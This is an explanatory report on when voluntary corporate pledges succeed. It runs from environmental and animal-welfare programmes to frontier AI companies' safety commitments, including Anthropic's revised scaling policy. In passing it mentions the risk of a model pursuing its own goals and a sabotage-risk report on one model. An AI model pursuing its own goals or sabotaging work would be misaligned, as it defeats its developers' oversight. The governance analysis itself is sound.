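The 28% comes from an American programme called 33/50, in which companies promised the Environmental Protection Agency to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Releases fell by more than the programme's goal of 50%. But one later study found that companies had made most of the cuts before the programme began. Another found a benefit in the chemical industry only when it included two ozone-depleting chemicals, which an international treaty required companies to phase out anyway.

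Even a programme that changes its members' behaviour may achieve little if few companies join. In Coglianese and Nash's version of a framework from *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009), a programme's overall effect depends on the number of participants and the average change each one makes. If a tenth of an industry joins and each member cuts pollution by 5%, the industry's pollution falls by 0.5%. Performance Track, the US government's flagship programme, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have joined.

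A British review is more favourable. *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business* (Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) examined 47 papers on 36 agreements and concluded that such agreements can be effective if governments implement and monitor them properly. It adds that some of the most effective agreements are hardly voluntary. Belgian battery makers, for example, met or nearly met their recycling targets every year, but they would have faced a tax and a fine if they had missed them.

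Under another of these agreements, British companies got an 80% rebate on an energy tax in return for environmental commitments, and 88% complied in the first period. But Resources notes that companies that fell short could buy emission permits instead, and few did, even though permits were cheap. This suggests that most companies found the targets easy to meet and the agreements cut emissions only modestly beyond what would have happened anyway.

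The newest synthesis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why the reviews disagree. It combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their members' environmental performance. An average across all programmes therefore hides differences in how effective they are.

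In this wider evidence, as in the count of ten, a traceable effect is the exception, but the effects are smaller. Energy programmes typically achieved about 5%, whereas the soy moratorium cut clearing by about 35% and American livestock antibiotic sales fell by a third. The measures aren't directly comparable, but we would expect a gap this wide if the best-known pledges are also the ones with unusually large effects.

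### Cage-free eggs

Food companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens are the main counterexample. Animal welfare groups won these pledges from almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies between 2015 and 2018, and later from companies elsewhere. These were parallel pledges, which companies usually made after negotiations or a pressure campaign.

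In about 2023, Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded many of the campaigns, reported that almost 1,000 companies had kept their pledge, or 88% of those whose deadline had passed by the end of the previous year. That rate is far higher than in any of the larger counts, and the sample is too big for chance to explain the difference. Even if the figure is somewhat exaggerated, most of these companies seem to have done what they promised.

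However, the figure is about three years old and excludes companies with later deadlines. If companies that found the switch easy chose early deadlines, the rate for the rest will be lower. The figure also comes from a supporter of the campaigns, though campaigners have little reason to overlook a company that broke its pledge, since a public failure gives them a company to target.

The 88% figure measures both the act and behaviour, two of the four tests, because the pledge is about what a company buys. To show that the pledges caused the change, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that made no pledge, in places where the law still allows cages. They would also need to check for leakage to companies without a pledge. The share of all hens living in cages would measure the harm better than the number of companies that kept their pledges.

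## Why did some pledges hold while others lapsed?

Companies mostly kept their pledges as long as breaking them would have hurt more than keeping them. The pledges with the best evidence of an effect had an exact rule, outside checks, a few dominant companies and some help from the state. Because these features occurred together, ten cases can't show how much each one mattered.

### When a promise is worth keeping

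A company that cares only about profit keeps a promise while

*c* ≤ *r* + *pL*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *r* is the company's own gain from complying, *p* is the chance that someone sees a breach, and *L* is what the company loses if they do. The benefit to everyone else doesn't appear. In the earlier example of ten firms, *c* was 10 and *r* was 3, so a firm would spend only if *pL* came to at least 7.

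Suppose that refusing soy from newly cleared land costs a trader $4 million a year in checks and dearer supplies. Careful customers pay it $1 million extra. If it cheats, there is a 50% chance that an auditor notices, and it then loses a contract worth $8 million. Complying is worthwhile, because 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, which is more than 4. Then the state withdraws a tax benefit worth $6 million from companies that follow the rule, as Mato Grosso did:

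| Situation | *c* | *r* + *pL* | Does the trader comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors catch half of all breaches | 4 | 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 | Yes |
| Auditors catch a tenth | 4 | 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 | No |
| Auditors catch half, and compliance costs the tax benefit | 10 | 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 | No |
| Auditors catch every breach, and compliance costs the tax benefit | 10 | 1 + 1 × 8 = 9 | No |

In the last row, even perfect monitoring wouldn't be enough to make the trader keep the pledge. Customers would have to threaten it with a loss of at least $9 million.

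When a trader leaves a pledge openly, the chance of detection, *p*, doesn't matter because everyone sees it go. But its loss from leaving, *L*, may shrink if its rivals leave too, because an angry customer then has no trader to switch to that still keeps the pledge. Each departure can therefore reduce the loss from the next. The cost of complying also depends on rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies cooperate more readily when they lose little if others fail to reciprocate.

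### Why groups sometimes manage without a law

A shared interest is not enough to make companies act. Olson (1965) showed this in *The Logic of Collective Action* with the example of firms in a competitive industry, which would all earn more if they all produced less, because the price would rise. But each firm gets only a small part of the benefit of its own cut, so it doesn't cut production. Olson concluded that a large group will not serve its common interest unless someone compels the members or gives them a separate reward for contributing. Small groups can do better, though they usually do less than would be best for them, and their biggest members tend to contribute more than their share.

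Olson's pessimism was partly wrong, according to Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In one set of laboratory experiments, eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one. A player who had *e* tokens and put *x* of them into the shared investment earned

*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*) × *F*(*X*)

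where *w* is the safe return per token, *X* is the total that all eight put into the shared investment, and *F*(*X*) is what it yields. An extra token raises a player's share, *x*/*X*, partly at the others' expense. The group would have earned most with 36 tokens in the shared investment. Standard theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and they put in even more.

Returns rose sharply once the players could talk face to face, although nobody could enforce what they agreed. When players could fine each other but could not talk first, they used fines so heavily that they lost much of the gain. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum after paying the fines.

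In a related experiment in Colombia, researchers told people from five villages to limit the time they spent harvesting from a forest, with a one in 16 chance of inspection each round. These villagers harvested more than people from five other villages who had no rule but could talk to each other. The rule resembles the meatpackers' agreements with Brazilian prosecutors, which were also weakly enforced. The comparison is limited, though, because villagers who meet every day have more reasons to keep their word than companies do.

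Ostrom also identified features that long-lived arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. These features included clear boundaries, monitoring by people accountable to the users, and penalties that started low and rose with repeated violations. In the long-lived arrangements, the people affected by the rules could also help make them, and the government recognised their right to do so. A later review covered more than 100 studies, two thirds of which supported her list.

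The soy moratorium had the boundaries and the monitoring, but by the end it lacked the other conditions. Farmers bore much of the cost but were not among the groups that ran the pact. After one violation, a farm could lose its main buyers for its whole crop. Then the state government turned against the pact. This helps explain why farmers fought it, though a pact that gave them a vote might well have had a weaker rule.

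### Pledges as clubs

Another theory, from *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), explains why a company might join even without a threat. It compares voluntary programmes to clubs whose members cut pollution and in return share a good reputation that outsiders can't use. That reputation raises *r* in the condition above. Audits, public disclosure and penalties stop members from enjoying the reputation without cutting pollution.

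A club of companies with strict environmental standards earns a better reputation but attracts fewer members. A bigger club is better known, but if every company belongs, customers can no longer use membership to identify the cleaner ones. Van 't Veld and Kotchen's *Green Clubs* (2011) models this conflict between a club's exclusiveness and the public's interest in having more firms take part. In the model, if monitoring is perfect, a government that can't control a club's size may prefer to let industry run the club when the public benefits are small, or environmental groups when they are large.

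This theory explains certification schemes better than it explains the soy moratorium. The soy traders gained little by standing out from each other, and their rule worked because it covered nearly every large buyer. Organisers need a small group if they want to recognise the best companies, but they need almost all the large buyers if they want to close a market to harmful goods.

Customers may also fail to reward pledges. People tell pollsters that they will pay more for greener goods, but often don't. Investors may punish a chemical company for staying out of a programme that its rivals have joined, without rewarding those that joined. A pledge in such an industry depends on the penalty for staying out (*L*), and the reward for joining (*r*) may be close to zero.

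The condition assumes that a company can comply. Potoski and Prakash point out that members may also fall short because they lack the skills or information to do so, especially small firms under pressure from a customer. Fines won't help those firms much. The large meatpackers had a weaker excuse. They said certain ranches were hard to trace, but a university team traced many of them.

### Testing the explanations

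The soy traders' promise was cheap to keep because farmers could expand onto millions of hectares that were already clear. But low cost doesn't guarantee that a promise will last. Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi promised in 2016 to keep sharing data on resistance, which costs far less than developing a drug, and neither now reports doing so. A cheap promise also tends to achieve little unless, as with soy, most of the cost falls on somebody else.

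Some precise pledges with a date and a measure held, while others lapsed. The drug companies promised in 2018 to deliver a common framework for factory waste that year and discharge targets by 2020, and they delivered both. The meatpackers were just as clear when they promised to monitor indirect suppliers within two years, but they missed the deadline by more than a decade. Precision makes a breach easier to see, which raises *p*, but it doesn't change how much a company loses from a breach (*L*), and the packers evidently expected to lose little.

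**Independent monitoring.** The soy pact had no detectable effect where nobody monitored it and farms weren't registered. But an outside foundation publicly counted the drug companies' antibiotic projects, and most of the companies still cut their projects. Few patients or hospitals would stop buying a company's cancer drugs because it had left antibiotic research, and monitoring doesn't deter companies that lose nothing when they are caught.

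Audited programmes have a mixed record too. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a site manages its effects on the environment, and an outside auditor must certify each site. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that those that joined ISO 14001 complied better with government regulations. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also introduced outside certification, but this had no visible effect on emissions.

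Pledges may be more likely to hold when a few buyers handle most of the trade. That fits the contrast between soy, where signatories began with about 90% of the Amazon market, and cattle in Pará, where the Greenpeace signatories had 26%. It doesn't fit the Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge, whose six members handled 60% of the country's exports but gave up in under two years. Their size made the pledge worth attacking and gave the competition agency an argument against it.

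Some pledges may have held because those who broke the rule were excluded. Soy traders refused to buy from farms on the list of violators, and the price those farms got usually fell. But exclusion doesn't explain why most food companies whose cage-free egg deadlines had passed seem to have kept their pledges, since they belonged to no group that could expel them. Campaigners could still embarrass companies that broke their pledges, so the size of the penalty probably matters more than who imposes it.

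**State backing or the threat of a law helped some pledges hold.** American drug makers agreed to remove growth promotion from their antibiotic labels when the regulator asked, and the new labels then bound every farmer. The agreements that prosecutors in Pará made with slaughterhouses also had legal force, but many of the slaughterhouses that signed had no monitoring system a decade later. A threat works only if companies believe it. At least some seem to have believed the threat of the coming EU deforestation law, and Global Canopy lists FriGol, a Brazilian meatpacker, among those that cited the law as a reason for tracing their goods.

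Governments can also reward signatories without saying so. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no favours to companies that joined its 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals. But Potoski and Prakash report a study in which inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies. Fewer inspections make compliance cheaper, which is the opposite of the Mato Grosso tax law's effect.

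### One group of companies, two promises

The best comparison comes from the drug companies' Roadmap of 2016, whose signatories kept their promise on factory waste far better than their promise on research. A difference in honesty, home country or type of business can't explain that, because the same companies made both promises. The promises did differ in what it cost to keep or break them:

| | Factory waste | Research |
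|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | Limited: changes at known plants | Open-ended: years of trials for drugs that doctors hold in reserve |
| Company's own gain | Easier access to some public contracts | Few sales |
| Chance that outsiders see a breach | Low at first, higher for certified products | High: outsiders count the projects |
| Loss if they do | Contracts, and possibly membership of the industry alliance | Very little |

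The comparison is evidence against monitoring as the main reason some pledges held and others lapsed. Companies checked their own waste until 2023, and outsiders could more easily tell when companies broke the research promise than when they broke the waste promise.

Buyers' requirements are a more promising explanation. According to the AMR Industry Alliance's *Responsible Manufacturing*, certification helps companies meet the requirements of tenders for the British subscription scheme and for antibiotics in the Nordic countries. A factory manager can therefore justify the expense by pointing to a contract. But certification began after alliance members had already reported much of their progress, so these requirements can't explain the early improvement unless companies expected such contracts.

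Cost is probably the largest difference, though the waste promise was also more precise and depended less on governments. Cost can't explain why GSK kept nearly all its projects when its rivals didn't, so managers' choices or a company's existing strengths must matter too.

### Do pledges delay laws?

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out a theory in which people have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so if companies clean up enough voluntarily, the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

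Suppose a law would be worth 12 to the public and cost 5 to campaign for, a net gain of 7. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth slightly more than 7, a law would add less than 5, so nobody campaigns. The public is no worse off than with the law, and companies avoid the remaining cuts. If the companies promise these cuts but deliver cuts worth only 2, the public ends up 5 worse off than with a law.

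Maxwell and colleagues also found that toxic pollution from American companies fell when membership of conservation groups grew. They took the growth in membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. There could be other explanations, such as direct pressure on companies from those members, but the result is what the theory predicts.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides more direct evidence that pledges weaken demand for a law. In its experiments with voters, activists and government officials, fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Wide participation also helps a pledge work, so anyone designing one faces a trade-off.

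Defenders reply that pledges make it easier to legislate later. The waste promise, for example, produced a standard that buyers can now write into contracts. The EU's deforestation law relies on a cut-off date and on tracing goods to a plot of land, as the soy pact did years earlier. Legislators might have chosen the same design anyway, but the pact had shown that it could work.

The history of farm antibiotic regulation in the United States gives some support to both sides. The regulator's voluntary request came after decades of inaction, so it can't have caused them, and it did lead to binding labels. But it still left wide scope for preventive use, which the regulator is now trying to narrow with another voluntary request.

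A pledge is most useful to legislators if it leaves them a tested rule and public data. The Consumer Goods Forum's pledge of zero net deforestation left them neither, because its members had never agreed on how to measure net deforestation. Vague pledges signed by a whole industry are the most worrying kind, because they can reduce demand for a law without giving anyone a way to tell whether they have failed.

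### When may rivals agree not to buy or sell?

Players in Ostrom's experiments did best when they talked and agreed on their own penalties. Competition authorities are wary of such conversations between rival companies, because firms like those Olson described could use them to cut output and raise prices. In most countries a company may decide on its own to refuse a supplier, but the legal risk usually begins when it agrees with its rivals to refuse the same one. This is why Indonesia's palm oil companies could dissolve their joint pledge and keep their separate policies.

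American courts treat price-fixing as illegal whatever its purpose. They also judge companies harshly for jointly refusing to deal with another business when they control something it needs to compete. In other cases they weigh harm to competition against benefits to competition. Public benefits such as safer buildings or preserved forests are not a defence in themselves. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

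EU law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. It is hard for forest pledges to meet the condition on consumers' share, because much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, such wider benefits count only if the people who gain largely overlap with the people who buy the product. Under British guidance from the same year, benefits to all UK consumers count if the agreement addresses climate change.

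The EU guidelines also describe joint sustainability standards that are unlikely to cause legal trouble:

- Any competitor can join through an open process, and nobody forces outsiders to comply.
- Members remain free to set stricter rules for themselves.
- Members exchange no more sensitive information than the standard requires.
- Outsiders can get access to the standard on fair terms.
- Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the members have no more than 20% of any affected market.

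A pact covering 90% of a market, like the soy traders', could qualify only if its members showed that it had no significant effect on price or quality. The guidelines are less strict about a shared database of suppliers with good or bad practices, provided that each company decides separately whom to buy from. That provision would have protected the most useful part of the soy pact, its list of violators, but not the promise to act on it.

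Since 2021 an exemption in EU competition law has also let farmers agree, with each other or with companies that buy from them, to follow environmental or animal welfare standards stricter than the law requires. The permitted aims include reducing the danger of antimicrobial resistance. Any restriction on competition must be indispensable to the standard, and at least one farmer must be a party, so buyers can't use the exemption to impose a rule on farmers who had no part in it.

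Rivals don't always need an exemption from competition law to raise standards. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry companies to replace standard chicken with chicken raised in better conditions. It found that shoppers valued the improvement less than it would cost them. Five years later it reported that the supermarkets, acting separately, had gone beyond the standards in the plan. Competition can push standards up when shoppers can see the difference on a label, but they can't tell by looking at a steak whether the calf was born on deforested land.

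When Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the soy pact, the majority also found that the pact helped protect the environment, according to Gazeta Digital's *Maioria do Supremo valida Moratória da Soja firmada há 20 anos*. A Greenpeace lawyer told Sá Pessoa that it seemed contradictory to recognise the pact's importance while upholding state laws that can weaken it.

### What ten cases cannot separate

Six features that a pledge either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, so ten pledges can't cover most of the combinations. The three pledges with a traceable effect also look much alike:

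| | Amazon soy | US growth promotion | Brazilian cattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost to signatories | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Precise promise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent monitoring | Yes | Yes | Direct suppliers only |
| Few dominant companies | Yes | Yes | In some places |
| Exclusion of violators | Farms | Farmers' use became illegal | Ranches, with gaps |
| State support | Until the tax law | Yes | Yes, with weak enforcement |

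Precision and monitoring are especially hard to tell apart, because nobody can check a vague promise. Exclusion works better when the companies doing it dominate the market. State support also overlaps with monitoring, since the soy traders relied on government satellite data and a public land registry.

Comparisons within a single pledge are more useful for explaining why pledges held or lapsed than a tally of the ten cases. The soy and cattle studies compared places with more and less monitoring, or places where signatories had larger and smaller market shares. These comparisons hold the promise and the signatories roughly constant, which a comparison of soy with palm oil can't do.

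The end of the soy pact is another such comparison, because the tax penalty was almost the only thing that had changed when the traders left. A hostile state can evidently end a pledge that works. It is harder to say whether a pledge can work without any help from a state, because all three pledges with a traceable effect had some.

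## What have frontier AI companies promised, and what have they done?

Most of the AI companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework have published one. They also promised to stop if a model is too dangerous, but by December 2025 only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks with conditions for halting both development and release. One of the six, Anthropic, had committed to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but dropped that commitment two months later. The European Union and California have made safety frameworks a legal requirement.

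### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to:

1. Have people inside and outside the company try to misuse its models, to find dangers before release (red-teaming).
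2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.
4. Reward outsiders who report security flaws.
5. Develop ways to tell whether AI made a recording or an image.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and the results of safety tests.
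7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Support AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are almost impossible to break. In the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and a company could claim to have done this by hiring one more person.

The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company promised nothing about a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

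In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access for this testing, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### What the White House scores measure

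Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each question if they found enough evidence that the company had done what the phrase described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

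As in the Forest 500, a company gets no credit for anything it hasn't published. A company that guards its weights closely but keeps its methods secret scores zero out of three on this promise, while one with weaker protection could score three by describing it on its website. Secrecy is reasonable here, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. The companies had promised to protect their weights, and only the sixth promise committed them to publish anything. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

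The 17% is therefore better treated as evidence that outsiders can't check how well companies protect their weights than as an estimate of how good that protection is. Some scores could also be too high, because the scoring relies on companies' own descriptions of what they do.

The study has no figures from before the companies signed and no comparison group, so it can't show what effect the pledge had. Earlier signatories tended to score higher. That could be because the promises took time to work, or because the first seven included most of the leading developers, which probably did more safety testing to begin with. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such a promise, companies report what they have done about it. That would help, especially if they also reported what they were doing before they signed.

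### The Seoul promise to stop

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories, listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), included the main American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). This was a much stronger promise than any made to the White House, because keeping it could cost a company its newest product. It works in four steps:

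1. The company decides how much of a severe risk, such as help with making biological weapons, would be intolerable. This is its threshold.
2. It tests its models to see how close they come.
3. It adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.
4. If the safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, it stops.

The main weakness is that each company chooses its own threshold in the first step. Suppose a model could help a biology graduate, but not a complete beginner, to make a known pathogen. A company whose threshold was helping graduates would have to stop if it couldn't block that help. A company whose threshold was helping beginners could release the same model, and both would have kept their promises. The Amazon soy traders, by contrast, all used the same cut-off date.

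### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, reported in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on devices such as phones. The original 16 signatories had done slightly better than the full group, but six of them still had no framework for severe risks ten months after the deadline. The total was still 12 in March 2026, when Williams and Freund counted Anthropic and 11 others in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

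Having a framework isn't the same as promising to stop. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), researchers recorded which of the 12 had conditions for halting development, release ("deployment") or both:

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
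| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

A company is still bound, at least morally, by a condition it agreed to in Seoul, even if its framework leaves that condition out. But staff would look to the framework for instructions, and outsiders would look there for evidence that the company had broken its word.

Even the clearest conditions leave a lot to judgement. Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its "critical" risk level and the company couldn't reduce the danger. OpenAI said it would not deploy a highly capable model until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An outsider can't tell from either phrase how much remaining risk would be acceptable.

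### How strong are the frameworks?

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, rated the same 12 frameworks in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

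Those scores are very low, but nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods, so it is fairer to compare AI companies with each other. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying each other, although adopting every best practice at once would be harder than adopting any one of them.

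All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit, which might catch a team that skipped a test to meet a launch date.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks. Revisions can be sensible, since a test designed in 2023 may be useless for a model built in 2025. But if a company deletes a promise without publishing an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it found a better method or wanted to avoid the burden of keeping the promise.

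The ratings measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company may test its models carefully despite having a vague framework, or ignore an excellent one. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, but the researchers published their reasons for all 780, so a company can dispute any of them.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set rules of the form "if a model can do this, we must have these safeguards". Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

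The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. A year later Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Many readers still took the promise as firm, and Anthropic did little to correct them.

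Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it needed to meet its own "ASL-3" standard. It put that standard into effect in May 2025. This is one of the few claims that an AI pledge caused a particular safeguard. Anthropic has an interest in making the claim, and fear of bad publicity might have led to the same filters. But it admitted at the same time that other parts of the policy had failed, which makes the claim somewhat more believable.

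Anthropic also had lapses and retreats. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard's security requirements. It explained the change by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters.

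On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards against future dangers moved to the second category. Anthropic said of these industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

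Its central reason was a commons problem. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It gave three further reasons:

- **Unclear tests.** Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. But the tests don't prove that it is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.
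- **Politics.** The company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead they had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost.** It had met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost, but the next levels might be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had described a security standard that would stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

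The timing suggests that the old rules were about to become burdensome. One threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February the company decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later the new policy abolished that threshold and kept only a much higher one. In the company's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which included some of what that explanation would have covered.

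### What remains of the promise

The new policy still contains promises to delay a model, but they depend on the competition:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
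| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, in fields where that could threaten international security.

No row covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. If it does arise, the policy leaves the company free to continue. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it may also pause whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, so the sentence adds little to its commitments.

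Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some duties. It must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress on them, but it calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments". Outsiders must check about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures, but they don't judge whether its models are safe.

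### The critics' reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worth nothing. They argue that if the company best known for caution can't keep such a promise, other companies have little reason to make one.

Williams and Freund took a middle position. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so losing the promise concerned them less than it did others. They also criticized the old policy for giving the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They thought it was better for the company to drop a promise openly than to keep one it wouldn't follow.

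But they also thought Anthropic had given up something valuable. If it had promised to pause and then released a dangerous model, it would have faced public outrage and possibly action from regulators. Releasing the model with a report admitting that the risk is too high won't cause the same reaction. A pause would also have shown governments that the company meant its warnings. And if only collective action can solve the problem, in their view, Anthropic should be pushing harder for laws that would bind everyone.

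Anthropic's argument about rivals is good, but it was just as good in 2023, when the company made the promise. By Anthropic's account, the changes since then were that governments had not followed and the next steps looked far more expensive. It is fair to say that the company broke its promise in spirit, since it led people to believe that it would stop. A breach of the policy's text is harder to argue, because the published policy included the exception and Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy.

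The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul, where the promise not to develop or deploy had no exception for careless rivals. The company could reply that the commitments let each signatory choose its own thresholds, and that it has now chosen different ones. If that reply is acceptable, any signatory can escape the promise by rewriting its framework.

### Have other companies made their promises conditional?

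Stelling and colleagues found that several of the 12 companies measured their models' risk relative to competitors' models. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

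Comparing a model with its rivals makes some sense, because withholding a dangerous capability achieves less if it is already available elsewhere. But small increases in risk can compound. If each company may release a model that raises the total risk from models on the market by up to 10%, eight releases at that limit would more than double the risk without any company breaking its rule.

A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, as METR quotes it, is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't change that baseline, though it can still affect what OpenAI does once a model crosses the threshold, if the company uses its exception.

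### The pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The promise of independent audits addresses a gap in earlier pledges, under which companies mostly assessed themselves. But the new pledge has no legal force (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026).

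A week earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further and called for mandatory testing of frontier models, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

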